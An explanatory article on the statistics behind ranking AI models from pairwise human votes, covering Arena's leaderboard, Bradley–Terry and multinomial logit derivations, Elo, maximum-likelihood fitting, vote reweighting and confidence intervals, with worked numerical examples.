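# Bradley–Terry and multinomial logit models for ranking AI systems from pairwise votes

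## Votes between two AI responses and the ranking made from them

The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor a score and calculates the chance that one beats another from the difference between their scores. The multinomial logit model covers choices among any number of options, and Bradley–Terry is its two-option case. Economists use multinomial logit to study, for example, how commuters choose between car, bus and train. In recent years, Bradley–Terry has become a standard tool for ranking AI systems. People vote for the better of two AI responses to the same prompt, and a computer uses many such votes to calculate a score for each AI model.

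The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

### How Arena collects a vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site sends it to two AI models and displays both responses without the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site suggests no prompts because people who can ask whatever they like have a reason to come, and their questions resemble real use. The visitor picks a response, and the names appear only after that, according to Arena's *How It Works*. The next response comes from a newly drawn pair, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). In the 2024 version, a visitor who could not decide could keep chatting until a winner emerged, or press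 "tie" or "both are bad".

Anonymity matters because a brand name could sway the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it before seeing the models' names, and votes in a side-by-side mode, where people choose the two models, never count. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

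Arena also collects votes from chats in which people talk to a single model of their choice, although the FAQ still describes this mode as having no voting. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10 percent of these chats into contests between two randomly drawn models, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the resulting votes have counted since 12 May. These votes differ somewhat from the older kind. They come in the middle of a conversation, and the prompts tend to be longer and harder. Arena also drops the cases where the user skips the vote, so each remaining vote is a clear choice of one response.

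Chiang and colleagues favored comparisons over marks out of ten because it is hard to hold many different people to one grading standard. One person might give a seven to a response that another would give a nine. A comparison avoids this problem, but the vote records only which response the person preferred, not how strongly.

The number of votes has grown a great deal since that paper, which reported around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on about 50 AI models by January 2024. By April 2025 the total had passed three million, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes and listed 427 models. In June 2026 Angelopoulos reported a total of more than 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months*, but that total covers the whole platform, where people also compare images, videos and web pages.

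The Arena project became a company in spring 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other firms. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with, so Arena has reason to please some of the companies it ranks. In October 2026 investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

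The site has nine million votes on 427 models, which form 90,951 different pairs, so an even spread would give about a hundred votes per pair. In January 2024 it would have given about two hundred, even though the site now has thirty-eight times as many votes. The actual spread is uneven. Models join and leave the pool at different times, and some pairs have probably never been compared.

### Why raw win percentages mislead

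The obvious way to rank the models is to count how often each one wins. Here are invented results for three AI models, with no ties.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | All votes | Raw win percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% of 500 | 86% of 70 | 360 of 570 | 63% |
| B | 40% of 500 | – | 80% of 1,500 | 1,400 of 2,000 | 70% |
| C | 14% of 70 | 20% of 1,500 | – | 310 of 1,570 | 20% |

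A beats B and also does better than B against C. B has the best raw percentage only because three quarters of its votes were against the weakest model, while nearly all of A's votes were against B. The raw percentage depends on which opponents a model faced as well as how good it is.

On Arena, Chiang and colleagues deliberately collected more votes on pairs of models with similar strength, because their order is hardest to determine. This is a sensible use of scarce votes, but it makes a model's raw win percentage a poor measure of its strength. A top model compared mostly with other top models will win about half the time, as will a mediocre model compared mostly with other mediocre ones.

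One fix is to calculate a model's win rate against each opponent and take the unweighted average. A gets 73 percent, B 60 and C 17, so A ranks first again. This average win rate, or Borda score, works well if every pair has met often enough to give a reliable win rate.

Suppose, though, that no one had voted between A and C. The Bradley–Terry model can still predict the result by assuming, put most simply, that odds multiply. A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at 4 to 1, so A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. The numbers in the table above were chosen to follow this rule exactly, but real votes may not. C might be poor in general but excel where A is weak, and then the prediction for A against C would be wrong, however many votes went into the other two pairs.

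The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers ran four ranking methods from AI leaderboards, sports and gaming on the same crowdsourced votes and found that both the method and its implementation can change the results. Arena used to publish Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

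### Utility, score and population

*Utility* is a number for how much a given user values a given model's response, and it can't be observed directly. A user who asks two models for a bedtime story will usually vote for the response with the higher utility, but not always, because she may skim or the two may be so close that she could choose either. Bradley–Terry treats this variation as random noise with a particular distribution, which determines how a gap in utility translates into a probability of winning.

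Each model's *score* is a single number, and the scores are chosen to make the recorded votes as probable as possible if the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold. Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding a hundred points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged. A score differs from a utility in that a utility belongs to one user and one response, while a model's score has to serve for all users and prompts. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying assumption that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap in quality, whoever the user is.

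So it matters who "everybody" is. The *population* is the collection of users and prompts that a ranking is about, and a *win rate* is the probability, over that population, that one model's response gets the vote against another's. A different population can produce a different ranking even if the models stay the same. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led the runner-up by 7 points, 1,527 to 1,520. On the same day, Arena (2026) published a ranking from only the 3,086,586 votes on software and IT prompts, where the lead was one point. Both leads are valid for their own populations, and the second is more relevant to someone who wants an assistant for programming. When Arena began to count votes from direct chats, it warned that scores might shift slightly and noted that the mix of prompts had moved towards coding and harder requests.

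A score is also an estimate, and different voters would have produced a slightly different one, so Arena publishes an interval around each score. In a sample printout from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is second of ten models, with a score of 1,098 and a 95 percent interval from 1,082 to 1,114. Arena also reports a "rank spread", the best and worst places that the intervals allow. The best place is one plus the number of models whose lower bounds are above this model's upper bound. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bounds are above this model's lower bound. In the printout, the early Gemini's rank spread is second to sixth.

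These intervals reflect random variation in the sample of votes. They shrink as votes accumulate, and with nine million votes they can become very narrow, but they do not account for a wrong assumption about how people choose. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Their method gives valid intervals even when the Bradley–Terry model does not describe the votes correctly, but the intervals are then for the best-fitting score under that incorrect model.

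### A model of votes and a meaning for "best"

Arena's text leaderboard displays the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Answering it requires a model of votes, which describes how people's preferences produce their recorded choices, and an objective, which defines "best". The best model could be the one with the highest utility averaged over all users, the highest average win rate, or the largest share of people who would pick it from the full list. Data can support or refute the model of votes, but it can't settle the choice of objective, which depends on the ranking's purpose.

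People easily confuse the votes with the ranking made from them, because a Bradley–Terry fit produces a ranking without anyone having to state an objective. Chiang and colleagues wrote that each model has a true score and that better models will have higher scores, and then chose Bradley–Terry as a standard score. Read in that order, "better" means scoring higher in the fit. This is harmless if all users want roughly the same thing, because the same model will then win under most reasonable objectives.

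Haghtalab and colleagues built an example in which users have different preferences. Two imaginary populations compare six AI models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60 percent of people rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse order. The second contains ten equal groups with more varied tastes, and everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. If each person votes consistently, every pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, and Bradley–Terry ranks the models from *a* to *f* for both.

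Now suppose that people try the top three models on the list. Everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40 percent of the first population find only the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last. Counting first choices shows this difference, because *f* is the favourite of 40 percent of the first population and of nobody in the second.

A better model of the pooled votes would not help the 40 percent. The Bradley–Terry formula does fit these votes badly. In the first population, *a* beats *b* 60 percent of the time and *b* beats *c* 60 percent of the time, so multiplying the odds predicts that *a* beats *c* about 69 percent of the time, but the true figure is 60. Yet even the exact win rate for every pair would not distinguish the two populations, because their win rates are the same. To help the 40 percent, one would have to decide that a large minority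 deserves a place near the top, and then collect information that pooled votes lack, such as which votes came from the same person.

The example is artificial, and real users are surely less polarised than two camps with opposite rankings. Only data can show how far real votes depart from a single shared ranking. Still, Arena itself claims the objective of representing people. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, compared participation on the site to democracy and described voting as the way the company represents people.

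The issue also affects AI training, because developers use the same likelihood (the probability that a statistical model gives to the votes actually cast) to train *reward models*. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and produces a number for how good the response is. Developers fit it to human comparisons as in the Bradley–Terry model, but with a number for each response instead of a fixed number for each AI model. They then train a chatbot to write responses that get high numbers. A reward model that doesn't reflect a minority's preferences can therefore shape the chatbot itself, whereas a leaderboard with the same fault gives that minority poor advice about which model to use. The comparisons may also come from far fewer people. Chiang and colleagues listed 338,704 conversations in a well-known preference dataset from Anthropic, more than Arena had at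 the time, and they came from 143 people.

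## From random utility to win probabilities

In a random utility model, a simple account of choice from economics, the *appeal* of each response is its fixed utility for the voter plus random noise. She votes for the response with the higher appeal. The distribution of the noise determines the formula that converts a gap in utility into a probability of winning the vote.

### Thurstone's noisy judgements

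The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wanted to measure qualities that people can only compare, such as the excellence of handwriting. People who compare the same two samples again do not always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone concluded that a sample's apparent quality fluctuates around its most common value, and that a person picks whichever sample seems better at that moment.

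The same reasoning works for AI responses. Suppose that response A has a utility of 1.0 and response B has 0.5, and that the noise in each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A wins unless the noise favours B by more than 0.5. The difference between two independent normal noises is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A's lead of 0.5 is 0.35 of these standard deviations, so A wins 64 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the probit form. If a and b are the two utilities,

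P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / 1.41)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Thurstone ran the calculation backwards. He started with the percentage of judgements in favour of A and worked out the gap.

This version assumes that the noise has the same spread for every item and that the two noises are independent. Thurstone considered it suitable only for rough measurement, and his full law allows for unequal spreads and correlated noises. Unequal spreads would matter if one AI model were erratic. With a utility gap of 0.5, A would win only 56 percent of the time if B's noise had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The noises may also be correlated. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood may overrate both samples, which does not affect her choice. He also noted that an unusually fine sample may make the other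 one look worse, which exaggerates the gap.

### Gumbel noise and the multinomial logit

Normally distributed noise is easy to handle for pairs but gives no simple formula for three or more options. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), Daniel McFadden considered a flexible version of the normal model impractical for more than four options with the standard algorithms of the time.

Using Gumbel noise instead removes the difficulty. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random values, such as the highest flood of the year, and looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that Gumbel noise is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

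Suppose now that a user chooses among responses A, B and C, which have utilities a, b and c, each with independent Gumbel noise. Let their strengths be p = exp(a), q = exp(b) and r = exp(c). Deriving the probability that A has the highest appeal takes four steps.

1. A's appeal is at most x when its noise is at most x − a. The probability of this is exp(−exp(−(x − a))), which equals exp(−p·exp(−x)). The formulas for B and C have q and r in place of p.
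2. The noises are independent, so the probability that B and C both fall below x is the product of their separate probabilities, exp(−(q + r)·exp(−x)).
3. The probability density of A's appeal at x is the derivative of the formula in step 1, which is p·exp(−x)·exp(−p·exp(−x)). Multiplying it by the result of step 2 gives the density for A having appeal x and beating both rivals. With S for the sum p + q + r, this is p·exp(−x)·exp(−S·exp(−x)).
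4. A can win at any value of x, so the last step is to integrate over all of them. The function exp(−S·exp(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, and its derivative is S·exp(−x)·exp(−S·exp(−x)). The expression in step 3 is p/S times this derivative, so its integral is p/S.

A's *menu share*, the fraction of choices it receives when users choose among all the options at once, is therefore

share of A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c))

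This is the multinomial logit model, and each further option adds one more term to the bottom line. With only two options it becomes

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

which is the Bradley–Terry model. The last expression is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that depends only on the gap between the utilities. Statisticians often write the same model as p / (p + q), using strengths instead of utilities.

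McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, derived the multinomial logit by assuming that each person picks the option with the highest utility for them. Other researchers had already used the formula, but its derivation from an economic theory of choice was entirely new, according to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published to accompany his Nobel prize. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, applied the multinomial logit to AI training, using choices of the best response from several. They point out that OpenAI's researchers collected rankings of several responses per prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but split each ranking into pairs.

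Gumbel noise is attractive mainly because it is convenient, but there is also a psychological argument for it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this argument to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 treated a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, the noise is approximately normal and Thurstone's model follows. If the strongest stimulus determines it, the noise is often Gumbel and Bradley–Terry follows. It isn't obvious which account better describes how voters compare two AI answers.

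The choice makes little difference for most pairs, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. In the earlier table, where A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 85.7 percent of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 86.3. Telling these predictions apart would take more than ten thousand votes on that pair. The predictions differ more in lopsided contests. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, Bradley–Terry predicts that C wins one vote in 82 against A, while Thurstone's model predicts only about one in 190.

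McFadden reported that independent noise with the same distribution for every option produces the multinomial logit formula for choices among any number of options only if that distribution is Gumbel. (He called it "Weibull", a name that now usually refers to a different distribution.) Pairwise votes can't confirm that the noise is Gumbel, because they depend only on the difference between two noise terms, and other noise distributions can produce the same distribution of differences. Those alternatives would give Bradley–Terry win rates for every pair but different shares when people choose among three or more options, so even a perfect fit to pairwise votes doesn't guarantee that the logit formula predicts those shares correctly.

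### Utilities, shares and rating points

Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their strengths are 2.72, 1.65 and 1. Dividing each strength by their total, 5.37, gives menu shares of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. In a vote between A and B alone, A wins 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65), or 62 percent of the time. B also beats C 62 percent of the time, because their utilities also differ by 0.5, and A beats C 73 percent of the time.

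Leaderboard scores of around 1,500 express the same kind of utility in different units. On the scale used in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The lead in points is therefore 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, or 173.7 times the gap in utility. A gap of 0.5 becomes 87 points, so if C had a rating of 1,000, B would have 1,087 and A 1,174.

| Gap in utility | Lead in rating points | Odds of winning | Win probability |
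|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 174 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| 2.3 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

On this scale, Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead on Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard amounts to winning about 51 of every 100 votes against the runner-up, excluding ties.

### The missing zero and the missing unit

Win probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so votes can't determine where zero lies. Utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 give the same win probabilities as −9.0, −9.5 and −10, so the three responses might all be excellent or all be useless. Fitting requires a convention to fix the zero, such as giving one model a score of 1,000, but this choice carries no information about quality.

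A reward model's scores can have a different zero point for each prompt. Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the scores of all the responses to one prompt would not change any predicted vote. If a response to a medical question scores higher than a limerick written for another prompt, the comparisons alone do not show that people value it more.

Votes also can't separate the scale of utility from the amount of noise. To show this, one can add a factor β, the *inverse temperature*, to the formula:

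P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(a − b)))

When β is high, a small gap in utility is enough for A to win almost every vote. When β is close to zero, voters choose almost at random. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes β as inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. A's chance of winning a vote depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a gap of 0.5 with a β of 1 gives A 62 percent of the votes, and so does a gap of 5 with a β of 0.1. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether A is slightly better and voters are careful, or A is much better and voters are careless.

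The usual solution is to set β to 1, which measures utility in units of noise. Thurstone similarly took one item as the zero of his scale and the spread of its noise as the unit. Tang and Feng assume that the data can identify the scores of AI responses only up to a shift and a positive scaling.

This makes it risky to compare score gaps between populations. The November leader, for example, was ahead by seven points on all prompts and by one point on software and IT prompts. Even with unlimited votes, a smaller lead on software prompts could arise because the models are closer in utility there, or because people judge code less consistently, which would pull every win rate towards 50 percent.

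Without noise, the response with the higher utility would win every time, and votes would show the order of the responses but not the distances between their utilities. The model can turn a 62 percent win rate into a utility gap of 0.5 only because it assumes a particular distribution for the noise.

### Adding log-odds along a chain

The odds that A beats B are exp(a) / exp(b), so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are a − b. For a chain of comparisons from A to B to C, the log-odds add up:

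(a − b) + (b − c) = a − c

In the worked example, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Adding log-odds is the earlier rule that odds multiply, written in logarithms. A chain can have any length, and every chain between the same two models must give the same total.

The converse also holds, so for pairwise votes the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to the assumption that log-odds add. Hamilton and colleagues credit the converse to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1955 derived Bradley–Terry from the rule that odds multiply. A short proof scores each AI system by its log-odds of beating a fixed reference system. If log-odds add, the log-odds of A beating B are those of A beating the reference plus those of the reference beating B, which is A's score minus B's score, as in Bradley–Terry.

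In 1983, Thomas Jech gave an argument for multiplying odds that does not involve utility. If A and C can be compared only through B, A counts as ahead when A beats B and B beats C, and C counts as ahead when C beats B and B beats A. Other results are ignored. With the win rates above of 60 percent for A over B and 80 percent for B over C, A is ahead 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of the time and C is ahead 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent of the time, so the odds are 6 to 1 in A's favor. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues call the claim a little bold, and they are right to be wary, because a direct match between A and C might turn out quite differently.

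Individual votes can form cycles even when log-odds are additive. If people cast one vote on each of the three pairs in the worked example, there is a 10 percent chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a 10 percent chance of the opposite cycle. A few circular results are therefore no evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the model requires the two cycles to be equally likely, so a strong tendency for votes to cycle in one direction would be evidence against it.

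### Luce's axiom and other routes to the formula

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the multinomial logit formula without assuming anything about noise. Under his choice axiom, when an option is removed, the remaining options keep their shares in the same proportions. In the worked example, A has 51 percent of the choices and B has 31 percent. If C is removed, A's share should become 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.31), or 62 percent, which matches the probability that A beats B under Gumbel noise.

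To prove the general case, let each option's strength be its share of choices from the full menu. By the axiom, its share on any shorter menu is its strength divided by the total strength of the options that remain. For two options with strengths p and q, the first option's share is p / (p + q), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. An option's utility is the natural logarithm of its strength.

Luce defended the axiom by imagining a person who narrows the full menu to a shortlist and then picks from it. He accepted that the shortlist may affect the outcome of complicated decisions, but argued that in simple ones the overall chance of choosing A, across both stages, should be the same whichever shortlist containing A is used.

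The axiom implies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the property that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The multinomial logit has this property because the ratio of A's share to B's share is exp(a) / exp(b), which does not include C's utility. Researchers can therefore estimate utilities from choices between two options and apply them to a larger set, although the property tends to fail when one option is a close substitute for another. Arena's visitors see only two responses at a time, so researchers can't use their votes to test the shares predicted for a larger set.

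The formula is older than any of these arguments except Thurstone's. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 to rate chess players, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it. Hamilton and colleagues collected many more derivations. Bühlmann and Huber, for example, required that each competitor's total number of wins contain all the information about its strength. Henery and later Joe looked for win probabilities that reproduce each competitor's number of wins but otherwise leave the results as uncertain as possible. Hamilton and colleagues also showed that, under a few plausible conditions, p / (p + q) needs fewer arithmetic operations than any other formula for a win probability.

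The many derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula explain why it is a natural first choice, but they do not show that voters behave as it predicts. The derivations overlap, and they rest on assumptions that real votes may not satisfy. For example, the condition on total wins implies that, for a given list of contests, it makes no difference which opponents a model beat.

### Inconsistent voters or different voters

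The noise in a random utility model can come from two sources. The same person may give different answers on different days, or people may each be consistent but want different things.

When A wins 62 percent of votes against B, every voter may have a 62 percent chance of choosing A, or 62 percent of voters may always choose A while the rest always choose B. If each person votes once, both populations produce the same results. McFadden described a single inconsistent chooser as formally equivalent to a population of consistent people with different tastes.

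Asking people to judge the same pair again would separate the two explanations. If people are consistent but disagree with one another, all of them would give the same answer twice, whereas only 53 percent would if everyone has a 62 percent chance of choosing A each time. Ordinary Arena votes do not provide this test, because each contest draws a new pair of models and usually uses a different prompt.

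Psychologists and economists have tended to interpret the randomness in choices differently. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the psychological tradition treats an individual's choice as inherently random, while McFadden treated it as fixed and attributed the randomness to what the researcher doesn't know about people and options. Thurstone allowed for both interpretations. He developed his law for one observer who judges each pair many times, then extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once. He considered this extension safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the samples.

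Differences in taste follow the multinomial logit only if a user who likes model A more than most people do is no more likely than anyone else to like model B more than most people do. This condition may well fail for AI responses, because tastes probably come in clusters. For example, someone who likes long answers full of bullet points will tend to like every model that writes them. Economists often handle such clusters with a *mixed logit*, in which each user follows a logit model with their own utilities.

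The two readings also lead to different advice, even though the 87-point gap between the two models is the same in both. If all users share the same utilities and disagree only because of careless voting, A is the better choice for everyone, including those who voted for B. If they disagree because their tastes differ, B is the better choice for 38 percent of them.

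## Estimating scores from votes

The Bradley–Terry formula converts scores into win probabilities, but a leaderboard's scores must first be estimated from recorded votes. The usual method, *maximum likelihood*, finds the scores that make those votes most probable.

Suppose that people cast 100 votes on each pair of three AI models, with no ties. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 70 times. Let a, b and c be the models' scores, and write σ(x) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so that A beats B with probability σ(a − b). If the votes are independent, the probability of all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. This product is the likelihood. Its logarithm peaks at the same scores and is easier to handle, because products become sums:

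log-likelihood = 60 log σ(a − b) + 40 log σ(b − a) + 60 log σ(b − c) + 40 log σ(c − b) + 70 log σ(a − c) + 30 log σ(c − a)

Chiang and colleagues minimised a quantity called binary cross-entropy, which is the same sum with the sign reversed.

Estimating Bradley–Terry scores from votes is a case of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs that make the two methods identical. Each vote is a row in a table, and each AI model has a column. The row contains 1 for one of the two models compared, −1 for its opponent and 0 for every other model.

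| Vote | A | B | C | Did the model marked 1 win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, A wins | 1 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| B against C, C wins | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| A against C, A wins | 1 | 0 | −1 | Yes |

The scores are the coefficients of the regression, so any statistics package can fit the model. The votes don't determine the zero point of the scores, so one score is fixed at 0. Extra columns can account for other influences on votes, such as which side of the screen a response appeared on.

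### Predicted wins equal observed wins

At the peak of the log-likelihood, its slope with respect to each score is zero. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so a vote that A wins adds 1 minus A's predicted probability to the slope for a, and a vote that A loses subtracts the predicted probability. A won 130 of its 200 votes, so the condition for A is

130 − 100σ(a − b) − 100σ(a − c) = 0

The two subtracted terms are the wins the scores predict for A against B and against C. The same condition holds for B and C. The scores therefore fit best when every model has as many predicted wins as actual wins.

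In the example, A's results against B match B's results against C, so B's score lies halfway between the other two. We can set b = 0, a = s and c = −s and solve for s. At s = 0 the model predicts 100 wins for A, which is 30 too few. The prediction rises there by 75 wins per unit of s, so we first increase s by 30 / 75 = 0.4. At s = 0.4 the model predicts 128.9 wins and the prediction rises by 67 per unit, so we add another 0.017 to make up the remaining 1.1 wins. This procedure is Newton's method, and two steps are enough here. The scores for A, B and C are 0.417, 0 and −0.417.

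| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 60.3 |
| B against C | 60 | 60.3 |
| A against C | 70 | 69.7 |

The totals match, but the win rates for individual pairs do not, because two gaps between scores can't usually reproduce three win rates. If the log-odds of A beating B and B beating C added up exactly to the log-odds of A beating C, A would beat C 69.2 percent of the time, slightly less than the observed 70. The fit spreads this disagreement over all three pairs. On the leaderboard scale, A leads B by 72 points.

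### When the votes do not determine a score

Suppose instead that A had won all 200 of its votes. No finite score would predict 200 wins, because every predicted probability is below 1. Raising A's score would always make the votes more probable, so the best score would be infinite.

A group of models can cause the same problem. If A and B each win some votes against the other, as do C and D, but A and B win every vote against C and D, the votes determine the gap within each group but put no limit on the gap between the groups. Ford proved in 1957, in a result cited by Fang and colleagues, that a finite, unique solution exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. This condition also rules out groups that have never been compared with each other.

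Large leaderboards with many votes between different models usually satisfy the condition, but a new model may not. One remedy is *regularization*, which subtracts a penalty for extreme scores from the log-likelihood. Suppose a new model wins its first ten votes, all against an opponent with a fixed score of 0. If the penalty is half the square of the new model's score, its estimated score is 1.63, which gives it an 84 percent chance of winning the next vote against that opponent. With a penalty one tenth as large, the estimated score is 3.36 and the chance is 97 percent. Both estimates are finite, but their size depends mostly on the penalty. A leaderboard can avoid this by waiting until the new model has lost a few times.

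### Elo and the order of votes

Elo, Arena's original rating system, has the same formula for win probabilities as Bradley–Terry, but it adjusts the two ratings after every vote instead of fitting all the votes together:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted probability)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. The maximum-likelihood fit uses all the votes at once and finds scores that make the differences in brackets add up to zero for every model, whereas Elo adjusts the scores once for each vote and then discards that vote.

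Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 with K = 32, and each wins one vote against the other. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A now has a predicted 54.6 percent chance of winning, so losing the second vote lowers its rating by 17.5 points. A finishes at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are swapped. A batch fit gives the two models equal scores in both cases.

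More votes do not fix the problem, because the most recent ones always have a large effect. For two equally good models with K = 32, the gap in Elo ratings would keep fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 75 points. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation but makes the ratings slower to get near their correct values. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the batch score converges to the true value when one exists, but the online score does not.

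It makes sense for chess ratings to favor recent games, because players improve and decline. When Chiang and colleagues announced the switch to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, they noted that standard Elo systems assume that a player's performance changes over time. A fixed version of an AI model should perform the same from month to month, so there is no reason to give its older votes less weight.

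### Weighting votes by how often a pair meets

If the Bradley–Terry assumptions are exactly right, the estimated scores will be the same in the long run no matter which pairs get the most votes. Extra votes on one pair only make some estimated score differences more precise. If the assumptions are wrong, the mix of pairs can change which model ranks first.

Here is an invented example in which A narrowly beats B but does much worse than B against C.

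| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1,000 | A wins 52% |
| A against C | 100 | A wins 60% |
| B against C | 100 | B wins 75% |

Models A and B have faced each other 1,000 times, and each has faced model C 100 times, so whichever of A and B has more wins gets the higher score. A has 580 wins and B has 555, and A leads by 8 points. If each vote between A and B has a weight of one tenth, all three pairs count equally. A then has 112 weighted wins and B has 123, and B leads by 27 points.

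Chiang and colleagues weighted votes in this way, dividing each one by the probability that the site would choose that pair. The site picked pairs in proportion to how much one more vote would shorten the interval around the pair's win rate. They wanted to estimate the scores that best fit all pairs when every pair counts equally, and the weights kept the many votes on close contests from dominating those scores.

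Arena still uses this principle. Its notes for July 2025 describe an improved scheme that weights each vote inversely to how often that pair of models is compared. The notes also describe the drawbacks: intervals become wider and more models end up tied. A rare pair's few votes together count as much as a common pair's many, so their random variation has more effect on the scores.

Under an earlier LMArena policy, a model was more likely to appear if it had a high score or a wide interval. Arena's April 2026 policy instead makes the probability typically uniform, with increases for some models, such as new or leading ones. According to both policies, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site sets. This claim is reasonable only if every pair has some chance of meeting. Reweighting cannot replace the missing votes between a model that Arena retired in 2024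 and one that appeared in 2026, so the score gap for such a pair depends entirely on the assumption that log-odds add.

### Standard errors when the model may be wrong

The more sharply the log-likelihood peaks, the more precisely the votes determine the scores. In the worked fit, the 0.417 gap between A and B has a standard error of 0.17, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.75, or 15 to 130 rating points. The 100 votes between A and B would give a standard error of 0.20 on their own. The other 200 votes reduce it because they allow an indirect comparison through C, which again relies on adding log-odds.

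This ordinary standard error assumes that the Bradley–Terry probabilities are correct and that each vote counts once. *Sandwich* standard errors relax both assumptions. For a single score, the formula is

variance = V / H²

H measures how sharply the weighted log-likelihood curves at its peak. V is a sum over votes, where each term is the difference between the vote's result and its predicted probability, multiplied by the vote's weight and then squared. With many scores, H and V become matrices, and the formula places V between two copies of the inverse of H, which is why it is called a sandwich estimator. If the model is right and all weights are 1, V is approximately equal to H, so the formula gives approximately the ordinary variance, 1/H.

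The sandwich formula matters for a weighted fit because the ordinary formula's variance depends on the scale of the weights. If every weight doubles, H doubles and the ordinary formula gives half the variance, even though there are no new votes. In the sandwich formula, V and H² both quadruple, so the variance stays the same.

Chiang and colleagues compared sandwich intervals with the *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples from the recorded votes, fits scores to each one and measures how much the scores vary. They chose to deploy sandwich intervals because these were smaller in large samples. According to Arena's changelog, however, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025, then switched to a closed-form calculation for the same broad class of estimators as the sandwich formula. The new intervals were nearly identical to the bootstrap's but took much less time to compute.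 LMArena's open-source package, which runs the public leaderboards, includes the closed-form intervals and the reweighting.

The sample printout from that package shows the last step. The early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a variance of 65.7, so its standard error is 8.1 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin of 16 points on either side of its score. The later version has a variance of 10.9 and a margin of 6.5 points.

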